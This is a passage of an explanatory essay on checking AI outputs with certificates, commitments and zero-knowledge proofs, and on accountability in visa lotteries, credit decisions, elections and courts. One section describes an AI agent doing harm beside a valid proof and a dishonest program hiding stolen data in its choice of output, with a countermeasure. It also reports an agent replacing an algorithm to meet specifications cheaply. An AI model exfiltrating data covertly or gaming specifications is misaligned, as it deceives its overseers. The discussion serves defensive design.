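Checking outputs requires a rule that determines whether an output is acceptable, using only information the checker has. The checker must also be much simpler than the system that produces the outputs. If a second neural network checks the first, somebody has to verify the second network, which may be just as hard as verifying the first.

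Users must also be able to tolerate a refusal. The checker guarantees only that no unacceptable output gets through, so a solver that never produces a valid certificate still satisfies the guarantee. Checkers also reject some good answers. When Theorem Labs had AI models translate a textbook from Rocq to Lean, its grader rejected even a correct translation if the accompanying proof failed, but the model could then try again. A collision avoidance system may not have time for another attempt, so it needs a fallback that is safe without a certificate. Only empirical evidence can show how often it will need that fallback.

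### A diagnosis, an essay and a forecast

A medical diagnosis fails all three conditions. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients, 9 of the 10 who have the disease test positive, and so do about 50 of the other 990. Given those figures, a certificate could prove that a patient with a positive result has about a 15% chance of having the disease. It could not prove that this patient has it, because that depends on a fact about the patient's body that isn't in the record. A biopsy might confirm the diagnosis, but it is another medical test with its own errors and risks. A doctor may also have to start treatment before the answer is certain, so a refusal can do harm.

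Rejecting an essay does little harm, because the writer can produce another draft. However, no rule determines which essays are good. A program can confirm that an essay has the right length and that every quotation appears in its cited source, but an essay can pass both checks and still be badly argued. A language model could grade the argument, but it would be about as complex as the model that wrote the essay.

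People have to act on a forecast before they can check it against the outcome. If a system gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, people planning a picnic have to decide whether to hold it before they see the weather. One dry day also wouldn't show that 70% was wrong. Over 100 such forecasts, it should rain on about 70 days, give or take 9 if the days are independent, so the forecaster's record is statistical evidence. A checker can only catch inconsistencies, such as a higher chance of heavy rain than of any rain.

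In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose adding a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. A certificate can then show that the system's behavior is acceptable according to that model. This supplies some of the missing information, but a certificate for a treatment would be only as reliable as the model of the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that "harm" is hard to formalize.

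### Side effects and the choice of question

A certificate covers only what the system returns. An AI agent could delete files or copy private data and still return a valid proof. In the Riemann case, the Lean and Mathlib communities protected the check by running it on an exported file, but anyone who compiled the source still had to isolate it.

Even a correct output can carry a hidden message. Suppose the rivalries link the guests into 1,000 separate groups. The program can switch everyone in any group to the opposite room and the division remains valid, so there are 2^1000 valid divisions. A dishonest program could encode 1,000 bits of stolen data in its choice of division. The organizer can prevent this by requiring the alphabetically first guest in each group to go to the red room, which leaves only one acceptable division.

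Specifications can leave out other things that users care about. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code met every specification, but none of them limited running time.

Somebody also has to choose what the certificate should prove. The organizer's certificate shows that no two rivals share a room, but not that the list of rivalries was right or that keeping rivals apart was the best way to divide the guests.

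It is safer for the user to set the question before the solver starts, as Necula's receiver did by publishing its policy. When the solver supplies both the question and the answer, readers may think it proved more than it did. One of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. According to Xena, the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture.

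## Tying a guarantee to each decision and identifying who broke the rules

A proof about one program does not cover a decision that another program made. In the United States, polling places have sometimes run uncertified voting software because officials wanted new features or bug fixes. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Accountable Algorithms* to argue that people need evidence about the program that actually ran. They want to establish procedural regularity, which means that an authority applied the same rules, set in advance, to every decision.

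To show this, Kroll and colleagues use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which let outsiders check a decision without seeing the rule or the data behind it. An authority could instead publish its program and data so that anyone could rerun each case, but a tax office that reveals how it picks returns for audit also tells cheats how to avoid one, and the returns are private.

### Sealing a value

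A commitment fixes a message in public while keeping it secret, like a sealed envelope. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, random-looking number. The tax office hashes its rule together with a long random number, called the opening key, and publishes the result. To open the commitment later, it reveals the rule and the key, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. The key is essential when only a few messages are possible. If a bank hashed the word "approve" or "refuse" without a key, anyone could hash both words and see which result matched.

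A commitment has to be hiding and binding. As Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, define these terms, hiding means that the commitment reveals nothing about the value, and binding means that nobody can open it to a different value. A toy version of a common scheme, the Pedersen commitment, shows where each property comes from. To commit to a number m between 0 and 10, pick a random r in the same range and publish the remainder when 23 divides

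> 2^m · 3^r

For m = 5 and r = 4, the product is 2,592 and the remainder is 16. An observer who sees 16 learns nothing about m, because each of the 11 possible values of m gives 16 with exactly one r. For example, m = 6 and r = 8 also give 16. The one-time pad is secure for the same reason, and the argument holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power.

But a cheat who knows both pairs can open the commitment as 5 or as 6. Binding therefore depends on how hard it is to find a second pair. Anyone who has two pairs can calculate which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23 (here it is 3^7), which solves an instance of the discrete logarithm problem. The problem is easy with a number as small as 23, but there is no publicly known way for an ordinary computer to solve it at the sizes in use. If someone found one, authorities could open old Pedersen commitments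 to any value they chose, although outsiders still couldn't read them.

### Proving a statement without showing the secret

Suppose the party organizer now has three rooms for the five guests, with the same rivalries as before (A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E and D–E). She wants to convince a skeptic that she has a division that keeps rivals apart, without revealing who goes where. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a way to do this in 1986:

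1. The organizer shuffles the three room colors at random, so that everyone in the red room might become "blue". She then makes a separate commitment to each guest's color.
2. The skeptic names a pair of rivals, chosen at random.
3. The organizer opens the commitments for those two guests, and the skeptic checks that the colors differ.

They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle each time. If the organizer has no valid division, at least one of the five pairs shares a color, and binding prevents her from changing the colors after hearing the question. So she passes a round with probability at most 4/5, and 100 rounds with probability at most (4/5)^100, about one in five billion. The skeptic sees only two different random colors per round, which he could have made up himself, so he learns nothing about the division.

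The method works for any claim that a short certificate can establish, because a program can translate the claim into a coloring problem of this kind. One such claim is that a particular program gave a particular output on a particular input. Modern systems are much more efficient. They rewrite the program as additions and multiplications, and they usually replace the skeptic's questions with a hash of the commitments, so the authority can publish a single proof for everyone to check.

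A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. An honest prover can convince the checker of any true statement (completeness), nobody can convince the checker of a false one except with negligible probability (soundness), and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. In most practical systems, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, so it depends on assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve, like those behind encryption.

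### From a secret rule to a checked decision

A tax office could apply the protocol of Kroll and colleagues to its audit decisions. A program f would compute each decision z from a taxpayer's return x and the office's secret policy y, such as the level of deductions that triggers an audit.

1. Before the filing season, the office commits to y and publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as the *Federal Register*.
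2. The taxpayer sends in x.
3. The office computes z = f(x, y). It publishes commitments to x and z, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed return and the committed policy give the committed decision.
4. The office sends the taxpayer the decision and the opening keys for x and z, so the taxpayer can confirm that the proof is about their own case.
5. Anyone can check the proof, and can check that every decision refers to the same commitment to y.

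Publishing the commitment early prevents the office from tailoring the policy to a person. Otherwise, a corrupt official who wanted to audit a critic could guess what the critic's return would look like and choose a policy that would select it. If someone later challenges a decision, a court can order the office to open the commitments, and the office can't substitute a more respectable policy.

With commitments alone, an office could seal a meaningless file or claim to have lost the key. The court would know something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst about the missing contents, as US courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. The zero-knowledge proof removes much of this problem, because the office can't produce it without a policy that fits the decision. The office can still defy an order to show the court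 the policy, but by then the public has already verified that the office applied it.

A policy of auditing everyone in one town would pass all these checks, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good or lawful. But the same technique can prove some other properties. For example, to show that a credit score doesn't depend on an applicant's gender, the program computes the score twice, with the gender reversed the second time, and the proof covers both runs.

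In a talk about *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll gives a reason for not trying to prove that a decision is legal. Legislators often leave laws ambiguous because they can't agree on anything more precise, so there is no complete specification that a decision could be proved to meet. He wants the proof to provide reliable evidence for the people who later settle the dispute. The protocol is therefore useful even for problems that fail most of the tests for a full specification, as long as the authority can write its own rule as a program.

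### Drawing the visa lottery

The article's main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers up to 55,000 visas a year to people from countries with low immigration to the United States. The State Department sorts applicants by region, puts each group in random order, and takes people from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect the Department favors its friends. Winners may face reprisals at home from people who assume the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States.

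Publishing the program would not resolve these suspicions, because it takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system and a second run gives different winners. An LSE blog post on the same research contrasts the program's draw with televised draws, where viewers can watch the balls come out of the machine.

Kroll and colleagues would have the program compute all its random choices from a seed, a short random value that anyone can use to repeat the draw. Whoever controls the seed controls the result, so several parties who don't trust each other can create it together. Each picks a random string, and they combine the strings with XOR, as in the one-time pad:

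> State Department: 0110  
> First charity: 1011  
> Second charity: 0011  
> Seed: 1110

If any one of the strings is random and independent of the others, so is the seed. But if the second charity could see the other two strings first, it could obtain any seed it liked. To get 0001, for example, it would submit 1100. The parties therefore commit to their strings before anyone reveals one. With real strings of 256 bits or so, the whole lottery could run like this:

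1. Before applications open, the Department commits to its program, and all the parties commit to their strings.
2. When applications close, the Department commits to the full list of applications in a fixed order.
3. The parties open their strings, and everyone computes the seed.
4. The Department runs the program and announces the winners, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program gives this result for the committed list and the public seed.

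The list has to come before the seed. Otherwise the Department could try different orders until its favorites landed in winning positions.

A party can still interfere by refusing to open its commitment, because whoever opens last can compute the seed before anyone else. Suppose an applicant has a 1% chance of winning, and the rules leave out any missing string. A friend who opens last can refuse whenever the applicant would lose, which gives the applicant a second draw and a chance of about 2%. Five friends who wait until everyone else has opened can choose among 2^5 = 32 possible seeds, which raises the chance to about 28%.

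No one can tell what the seed should have been without the missing string, so assuming the worst about that string doesn't help. A large fine might deter the refusal. Each party could also split its string into coded pieces and give one to each of the others, so that a majority can recover the string if its owner disappears. This works as long as most of the parties are honest. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that if half of them may cheat, no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can completely remove the cheaters' advantage.

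Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing in other sources of randomness, such as a public draw or numbers that applicants choose themselves. Every source has a weakness. Someone can chill ping-pong balls so that an accomplice can feel which ones to pick, and an employee of a US lottery association went to prison after planting software on the computer that drew the numbers.

The proof does not rule out two further problems. First, the Department could add fake applications to the list and give any winning places to people it favors. Applicants can check that their own entries are on the list, but it is harder to show that every entry belongs to a real person. Kroll and colleagues refer to research on secure voting for methods. Second, the program could be wrong. In 2011 the Department withdrew its results after a programming error caused more than 90% of the winners to come from the first two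 days of applications. A zero-knowledge proof would still have confirmed that the committed program chose those winners. A review or a formal proof is needed to establish that the program draws fairly, and the zero-knowledge proof then shows that this program made the draw.

The protocol also does not oblige anyone to hold a lottery. In September 2026 the Department suspended all diversity visas to review its screening, according to Hindustan Times' *US halts diversity immigrant visa issuance worldwide* (2026). It had also failed to open registration for the 2027 lottery. On October 29 a federal appeals court put on hold an order to open registration, according to Rahman's *Green Card Update* (2026).

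### Naming the parties who caused a violation

When a check fails, people want to know who is responsible. In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) turned accountability into a property that a computer can verify. They look for the parties who caused a particular violation rather than everyone who broke the protocol, because some deviations leave no trace. For example, one dishonest party can pass a secret to another without anyone noticing.

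Let φ be a security property, such as "no secret leaks", and let t be a run of the protocol in which φ fails. A set of parties S belongs in the correct verdict on t if

> there is a relevant alternative run in which exactly the parties in S are dishonest and φ still fails, and no smaller set inside S has such a run.

A protocol provides accountability for a guarantee φ if its verdict is correct for every possible run. If φ holds, the correct verdict is empty. If φ is violated, the correct verdict names every set of parties responsible for the violation and no one else.

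The word "smaller" excludes bystanders from the verdict. Suppose any two of three people, A, B and C, can reconstruct a secret together, and A and B do so. Neither could have done it alone, so the verdict is the single set {A, B}, which means they are jointly to blame. If A also reconstructs a different secret with C, the verdict has two sets, {A, B} and {A, C}.

The main example is a hospital that lets doctors open any patient's file, because an emergency may leave no time to ask for permission. A trusted monitor grants and logs every request that carries a doctor's digital signature. A request for the file of another doctor's patient counts as exceptional, and φ is the property that no exceptional request is granted.

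| What happened | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Doctors opened only their own patients' files | Empty |
| Doctor 1 and doctor 2 each signed an exceptional request | {doctor 1} and {doctor 2} |
| The same, and doctor 3 was also dishonest but signed nothing | {doctor 1} and {doctor 2} |
| Doctor 1 signed a request and the chief of medicine approved it, through a separate approval procedure | {doctor 1, chief} |

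In the first three cases, anyone with the log can reach the verdict by listing the signatures on exceptional requests. The last case is harder because Doctor 1 could have sent the request directly, without the chief. If that counts as a relevant alternative, {doctor 1} is a smaller sufficient set, and the chief is not blamed. Künnemann and colleagues expect people to object, "But that is not what happened!" They therefore count only alternatives in which the monitor follows the same path through its program, so the alternative must also use the approval procedure.

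Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which alternatives should count, so part of the definition is a choice. The third row also depends on that choice, because doctor 3 could have signed a request. The definition also treats all the dishonest parties as one adversary. If they were separate, one could secretly incite another, and nobody could tell from any log who had started it.

Some protocols make it impossible to tell who broke the rules. Suppose Sam sends a number to both Ann and a judge, and Ann forwards it to the judge. If the judge receives 5 from Sam and 7 from Ann, either Ann changed the number or Sam sent her a different one, and the judge can't tell which. If Sam has to sign the number and Ann has to forward the signature, a mismatch can only be Sam's fault.

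Künnemann and colleagues translate accountability into a list of simpler properties, between 7 and 31 in their examples, and check them with Tamarin, a program that verifies security protocols. Tamarin found two mistakes within five seconds that they hadn't noticed in their first design for the hospital. In one of them, the monitor could confuse a direct request with a request for approval.

### When a taxpayer lies

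An earlier analysis had found a fault of this kind in the protocol from Kroll's dissertation, on which the article draws. Any subject could falsely accuse the authority of cheating. Kroll had considered only how to hold the authority to account, so the authority made the commitment to the taxpayer's return, and no signature showed who had sent what. Suppose a taxpayer sends a return reporting $50,000 of income, then claims that it reported $30,000 and that the decision is wrong. An outsider can't tell whether the taxpayer is lying or the office altered the return, just as the judge couldn't choose between Sam and Ann.

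Künnemann and colleagues had both sides sign their messages and repaired the protocol in two ways. In one version, the taxpayer makes and signs an additional commitment to the return, and the office puts it in a public log beside its own. In the other, the taxpayer makes the commitment that the office must use in its zero-knowledge proof. Tamarin took 97 and 34 minutes on an ordinary processor to prove that the two versions give correct verdicts on both the office and the taxpayer. A journalist or a member of the public can run the judging procedure, so nobody has to appoint a trusted judge.

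The proofs have limits. The judging procedure sometimes depends on whether the decision follows from the return and the secret policy, because an office might keep bad records and still reach the right result. Only someone with access to the policy can check that, so in practice a disputed case may still need a court. The office can also stall by never producing a valid proof, and the theorem doesn't count delay as a violation. Künnemann and colleagues' definition of accountability can't express whether numbers are indistinguishable from random ones, so they had to leave out the protocol's random choices, and the theorem doesn't cover the visa lottery.

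### Which AI model gave the answer?

In a trained network, the weights are the secret policy. A company can commit to them once and then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that the committed weights produced it. Balan and colleagues mention customers who pay for a large model and can't tell whether the company is serving a cheaper one. A bank could use the same kind of proof to show a refused applicant that the decision came from the model its regulator approved.

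Such proofs are short and quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the zkLLM system on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check, and its size was 183 kilobytes. For the 13-billion-parameter version, *DiFR* (2025) reports that producing a proof for one pass through the network took 803 seconds.

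A language model makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. That estimate is probably far too high, because the company has to commit to the weights only once, and a single proof could cover the whole answer. The proof would be of one longer pass, in which the model processes the finished answer and recomputes its prediction at every position. Even so, spending minutes on a proof for text that takes a few seconds to generate is impractical for most services.

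Developers are trying several ways to reduce the delay. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a network separately, so many machines can work at once, and needs about 7 kilobytes per layer for small models. The faster method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only those along a path through the network. The customer can check the result in about 12 milliseconds, but the method reveals some of the weights and leaves the rest of the computation unchecked.

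Auditors can also check a sample of requests. If a company swaps the model on 1% of requests, and an auditor demands full proofs for 500 chosen at random after the company has committed to all of them, the auditor has a 99.3% chance of catching at least one swap. A secure chip can instead sign a statement of which program it ran, but this requires trust in the chip and its manufacturer. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, compare these options and conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are most suitable when an auditor asks about particular decisions. That fits the refused applicant, who needs proof about their own decision and can wait a few minutes for it.

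Most of these systems calculate with whole numbers, so developers have to round the weights and intermediate values. The bank's model usually runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the rounded model can give a different answer in borderline cases. To tie the proof to the decision, the bank would have to make its decisions with the rounded model, or at least rerun each case on it and treat any disagreement as an error.

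### Proofs about training

Proving how a company trained a model takes much more computation, because training repeats a longer calculation many thousands of times. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects the computing requirements of earlier systems and compares them with those of its own method, which avoids the problem by proving something else.

| What the proof covers | Model | Parameters | Time to prove |
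|---|---|---|---|
| A whole training run | Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments |
| A whole training run with privacy protection | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| One training step | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
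| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | Four language models | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | A language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

At 15 minutes a step, proving 10,000 training steps for VGG-11 would take more than three months. The proofs in the last two rows are fast because they involve no training. Liang and colleagues prove only that the committed weights achieve a certain score on text that an auditor has chosen. A company could have trained the model on stolen data, or copied the weights from a competitor, and the proof would still be valid.

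Their times are also estimates, because they measured the main operations separately, on artificial inputs, and added up the results instead of proving one complete run. The 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards (Kimi K2 is more than 70 times as large). But proving time rose only 8.3-fold when the number of parameters rose 104-fold.

In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that covered the whole chain from the original data through training to an individual answer. Methods existed for most stages, but they had been built separately. A customer needs to know that the model in one proof is the same as the model in the next, and commitments can establish this if every stage uses the same ones.

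### Certifying a model for cases nobody has seen

A regulator usually wants to know how a model will perform in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model certified to perform well on a fixed set of audit cases may still perform poorly on new cases, even when these come from the same population. The zero-knowledge proof in the certificate can still be sound, because it covers only the audit cases.

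Luck and colleagues therefore changed the definition. Under theirs, a certification method is secure only if a model that lacks the required property in the whole population fails the audit with high probability, however the company produced the model. They also proved that a simple protocol meets this definition:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh cases at random from the population and sends them to the company.
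3. The company proves in zero knowledge that the committed model does well enough on those cases.

Because the company has already committed, the model can't depend on the cases. They are then an ordinary random sample, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading they can be. For n independent cases, the error rate in the sample differs from the true error rate by more than δ with probability at most

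> 2e^(−2nδ²)

To estimate the error rate to within 0.02 with 99.9% confidence, we set this expression to 0.001 and solve for n, which gives about 9,500 cases. Luck and colleagues round this up to 10,000. Suppose a regulator wants an error rate of at most 5%, and the auditor passes any model with up to 7% errors in the sample. A model with a true error rate of 5% then passes almost every time, and a model with a true error rate above 9% has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing.

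So this part of the guarantee is statistical, even though cryptography protects every step. Halving δ requires four times as many cases. To measure an error rate to within 0.001, which might be necessary for a medical device, the auditor would need 3.8 million cases. If each case needed its own pass of 512 tokens, proving 10,000 cases on one graphics processor would take about 5 days for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 15 days for one with 13 billion, based on Liang and colleagues' time estimates.

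Each audit also needs new cases, because the company sees them during the audit and the auditor can't reuse them for the company's next model. Every update to the weights needs a new commitment and audit. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting fresh data regularly, testing continuously on real users' cases, or using further cryptography to keep the audit cases hidden. The auditor should also limit the number of attempts. A company that submits 1,000 bad models, each with a 0.1% chance of passing, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

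Fresh cases help only with properties that a sample can measure. Luck and colleagues leave open how to certify that a company trained its model with differential privacy, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one person in the training data. That property depends on data that the company itself chose. The guarantee also assumes that the auditor samples from the population the model will serve. If a bank passes an audit on city applicants and then starts lending in the countryside, the 9% limit no longer applies.

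When the assumptions hold, the commitment links the audit to each later decision. A refused applicant can check that the certified model handled their application and that its error rate was at most 9% when the auditor tested it. Their refusal may still be one of the model's errors, even if every proof is valid and no one broke the protocol.

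## When law and practice still require reasons or evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kortz gave vote counting as an example of a problem that a theoretical guarantee might settle. Election specialists usually ask instead for paper ballots and a hand check of some of them after the count. They would have good reasons to do so even if the counting software came with a proof.

### Checking the result instead of the machine

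Rivest and Wack (2006) introduced software independence in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*. A voting system has this property if an unnoticed software fault can't change who wins without leaving some way to detect the change. To test a system, we imagine someone who can secretly replace all its software. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails because nobody could tell that the totals were false, while a scanner that reads paper ballots passes because people can recount the ballots. Paper usually also lets officials correct the result without a new election, a property Rivest (2008) calls strong software independence in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*.

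Rivest argued that proving complex voting software correct was practically impossible, and suggested banning voting systems that depend on such software. If officials allowed these systems anyway, he wanted the manufacturer to publish the source code and supply a formal proof, and the machine to permit proof that it was running the right program. His argument that such proofs are too difficult is weaker now that AI models have proved properties of more than a hundred existing software libraries. But a proof about the counting program starts from the scanner's records, so it doesn't cover a mark the scanner missed because its lens was dirty. Officials would also need evidence that the proved program ran on every machine on election day. Checking the paper ballots by hand can reveal a wrong count whatever caused it.

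Election officials also have to convince the losing side. Appel and Stark (2020) write that officials should find the true winner and give voters convincing evidence that they did. Germany's Bundesverfassungsgericht similarly held, in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, that when voting machines are used, citizens must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge". A proof in Lean would hardly meet this standard, because most voters would have to rely on the few people who can read its specification.

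Official certification of voting machines has a similar weakness. Philip Stark and David Wagner objected in 2012 that certification raises the price of the machines without making results much easier to check. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) summarizes their alternative of requiring local officials to audit each election. Officials would then have a reason to buy equipment that is easy to audit.

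### A small audit

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines a risk-limiting audit as one that has at least a stated probability of correcting a wrong reported outcome and never overturns a right one. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at most a 5% chance of going uncorrected. The risk limit is not the probability that the announced winner lost, which also depends on how often reported outcomes are wrong.

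Suppose the machines report 60% of the votes for one candidate and 40% for the other. In a common method called BRAVO, officials keep a running score that starts at 1. They draw ballots at random, putting each one back before the next draw. A ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.2, which is twice 0.6, and a ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8, which is twice 0.4. When the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, they confirm the result. If the sample splits exactly as the machines reported, the score is:

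> After 100 ballots: 1.2^60 × 0.8^40 ≈ 7.5  
> After 150 ballots: 1.2^90 × 0.8^60 ≈ 20.5

So about 150 ballots are enough, even in an election with millions of voters. If the reported winner really tied or lost, each draw is at least as likely to multiply the score by 0.8 as by 1.2, so on average the score doesn't grow. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or unfavorable game and can't go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.

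The 60% figure came from the machines, but the argument doesn't assume it is accurate. A false figure can make the audit longer, but it can't raise the risk above 5%. Close elections need larger samples. With a reported split of 52% to 48%, the score reaches 20 only after about 3,750 ballots if the sample matches the report. If the score stays below 20, officials eventually count every ballot by hand. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) describes a more efficient method, which Rhode Island used to audit its 2021 elections, and notes that some US states require such an audit before certifying a result.

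Auditors can also save work by checking a weaker claim. In a parliamentary election, people may mainly want to know whether a party won a majority. Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, found in simulations, some based on India's 2014 election, that auditing only the majority can cut the number of ballots auditors must check almost a thousandfold compared with auditing every seat the winning party reportedly won. However, some individual seats could still have gone to the wrong candidate.

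A proof about the software is more useful when the voting rule is complicated. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) concerns a method in which voters rank candidates and a computer redistributes votes over many rounds. Its definitions distinguish the paper ballots from the machine's record of them. A proof can show that the program applied the rule correctly to the record. Officials then compare a random sample of ballots with their entries in the record to check that there are not enough discrepancies to change the winners.

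Greenhalgh and Jefferson (2025) want elections that require no trust in either people or software. Paper ballots don't quite achieve this, because a hand count generally won't show whether someone added or removed ballots before the audit. Officials therefore also need a compliance audit, which checks whether they stored the ballots securely. Cryptographic voting systems let people verify the outcome electronically without trusted paper, but *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) acknowledges that every chain of evidence needs some assumptions.

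### A refusal over €10 a month

A voter wants to know whether the count was right, but someone who can't get credit usually also wants to know what counted against them. In Austria, a phone company refused a customer, CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and cited trade secrets as a reason not to say more.

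The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the data protection regulation gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The ruling settled much of the dispute over the regulation that was under way in 2017, at least for decisions based solely on automated processing. The main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail doesn't satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

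A proof that a lender followed its rule doesn't tell an applicant why she was refused. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores more than 600 points and refuses an applicant with 580. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the bank's committed scorecard gives 580 points for the data on file. If the bank also tells her that two missed payments lowered her score by 40 points, she can see that she would have scored 620 without them. She may find that the payments belong to someone with the same name. If they are her own, she may argue that the bank promised to disregard them or can't lawfully count them. The proof takes the data and the rule as given, so it would be valid even if she were right about any of these objections.

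Proofs could still have helped with another part of CK's case. The Austrian court doubted that Dun & Bradstreet's account was true and asked an expert what CK would need to check it. The expert's list included the formula, the value given to each of her characteristics, and a year of scores produced by the same rule. Disclosing these would have exposed the company's method and possibly other people's data. A zero-knowledge proof could instead give CK a reason to believe a short explanation, by showing that the committed formula gives her score and that a stated change in her data would have produced a passing one.

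The judgment requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A national law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did. The judgment doesn't address zero-knowledge proofs, but a company that offered only a proof would probably not meet this requirement, since the authority or court couldn't weigh the interests without seeing the information.

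### Principal reasons

US lenders must also give reasons when they refuse credit, although the reasons can be very brief. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must name the principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors they actually considered. They don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. They must name a principal factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

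For scoring systems, the comment accepts several ways to select the reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
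| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Income | 40 | 45 | 65 |

Compared with those who narrowly passed, the applicant lost the most points on length of residence (10, against 5 for income). Compared with everyone, she lost the most on income (25, against 12 for length of residence). Both answers are accurate, but an applicant who is told only about her length of residence may not think to mention a recent raise. A lender could easily specify either method and prove that every notice follows it, but the choice between them depends on what would help applicants most.

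Lenders that use complex AI models may be tempted to pick a plausible reason for a decision from a standard list. In 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to do this if the listed reasons don't accurately reflect the decision. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) reports that the bureau withdrew this guidance and an earlier circular on complex algorithms in May 2025. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the withdrawal notice did not question the guidance's analysis or conclusions. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the underlying regulation, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

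### Secret software in court

Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that proofs should have a larger role in law, because the law often forces people to choose between exposing a secret and leaving a claim unchecked. For example, TargetSmart, a political data firm, showed its code and client information to a prospective investor under a confidentiality agreement. It alleged in a lawsuit that the investor represented its main competitor and had passed the information on. The agreement let TargetSmart sue for damages but couldn't undo any leak.

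Cryptography can prevent such leaks by revealing only the answer to a question. If one company accuses another of stealing a secret formula, each can enter its formula into a joint computation that applies the court's test for whether the two are too similar. The court learns the result, and neither company sees the other's formula. For secret government programs, Bamberger and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs like those of Kroll and colleagues.

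Surveillance is a good candidate for this kind of proof because secrecy there can have a legitimate purpose. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system in which judges, police and technology companies commit to their actions on sealed surveillance orders, prove that those actions are consistent, and jointly compute public statistics. The implementation was efficient enough for the whole US federal court system. Even a narrow proof is an improvement, since outsiders would often know almost nothing without it.

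Whether a proof would expose a problem in secret software depends on which property is being proved. New York City's crime laboratory used software called FST to assess whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the source code to a defense expert, who found that the program sometimes omitted some of the data from its calculation. The laboratory had added this function after a state commission approved the software. Bamberger and colleagues discuss a similar case in an appendix. A commitment to the approved version would have exposed the change without publishing the code. A proof that the program matched its published formula would have failed if the formula used all the data. But a proof of some other property could have succeeded despite the problem, which the expert found by reading the code without knowing in advance what to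 look for. Courts therefore have reason to keep confidential inspection available alongside proofs.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a way to prove that officials obeyed a rule without revealing the rule. It opens with a Kafka passage whose narrator is convinced that the nobles scrupulously apply their secret laws but still finds it "extremely painful" to live under laws one doesn't know. The protocol could give the narrator a good reason for that conviction, but it wouldn't relieve the pain, because people can't plan around a secret rule or campaign to change it.

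### What standards and regulators ask for

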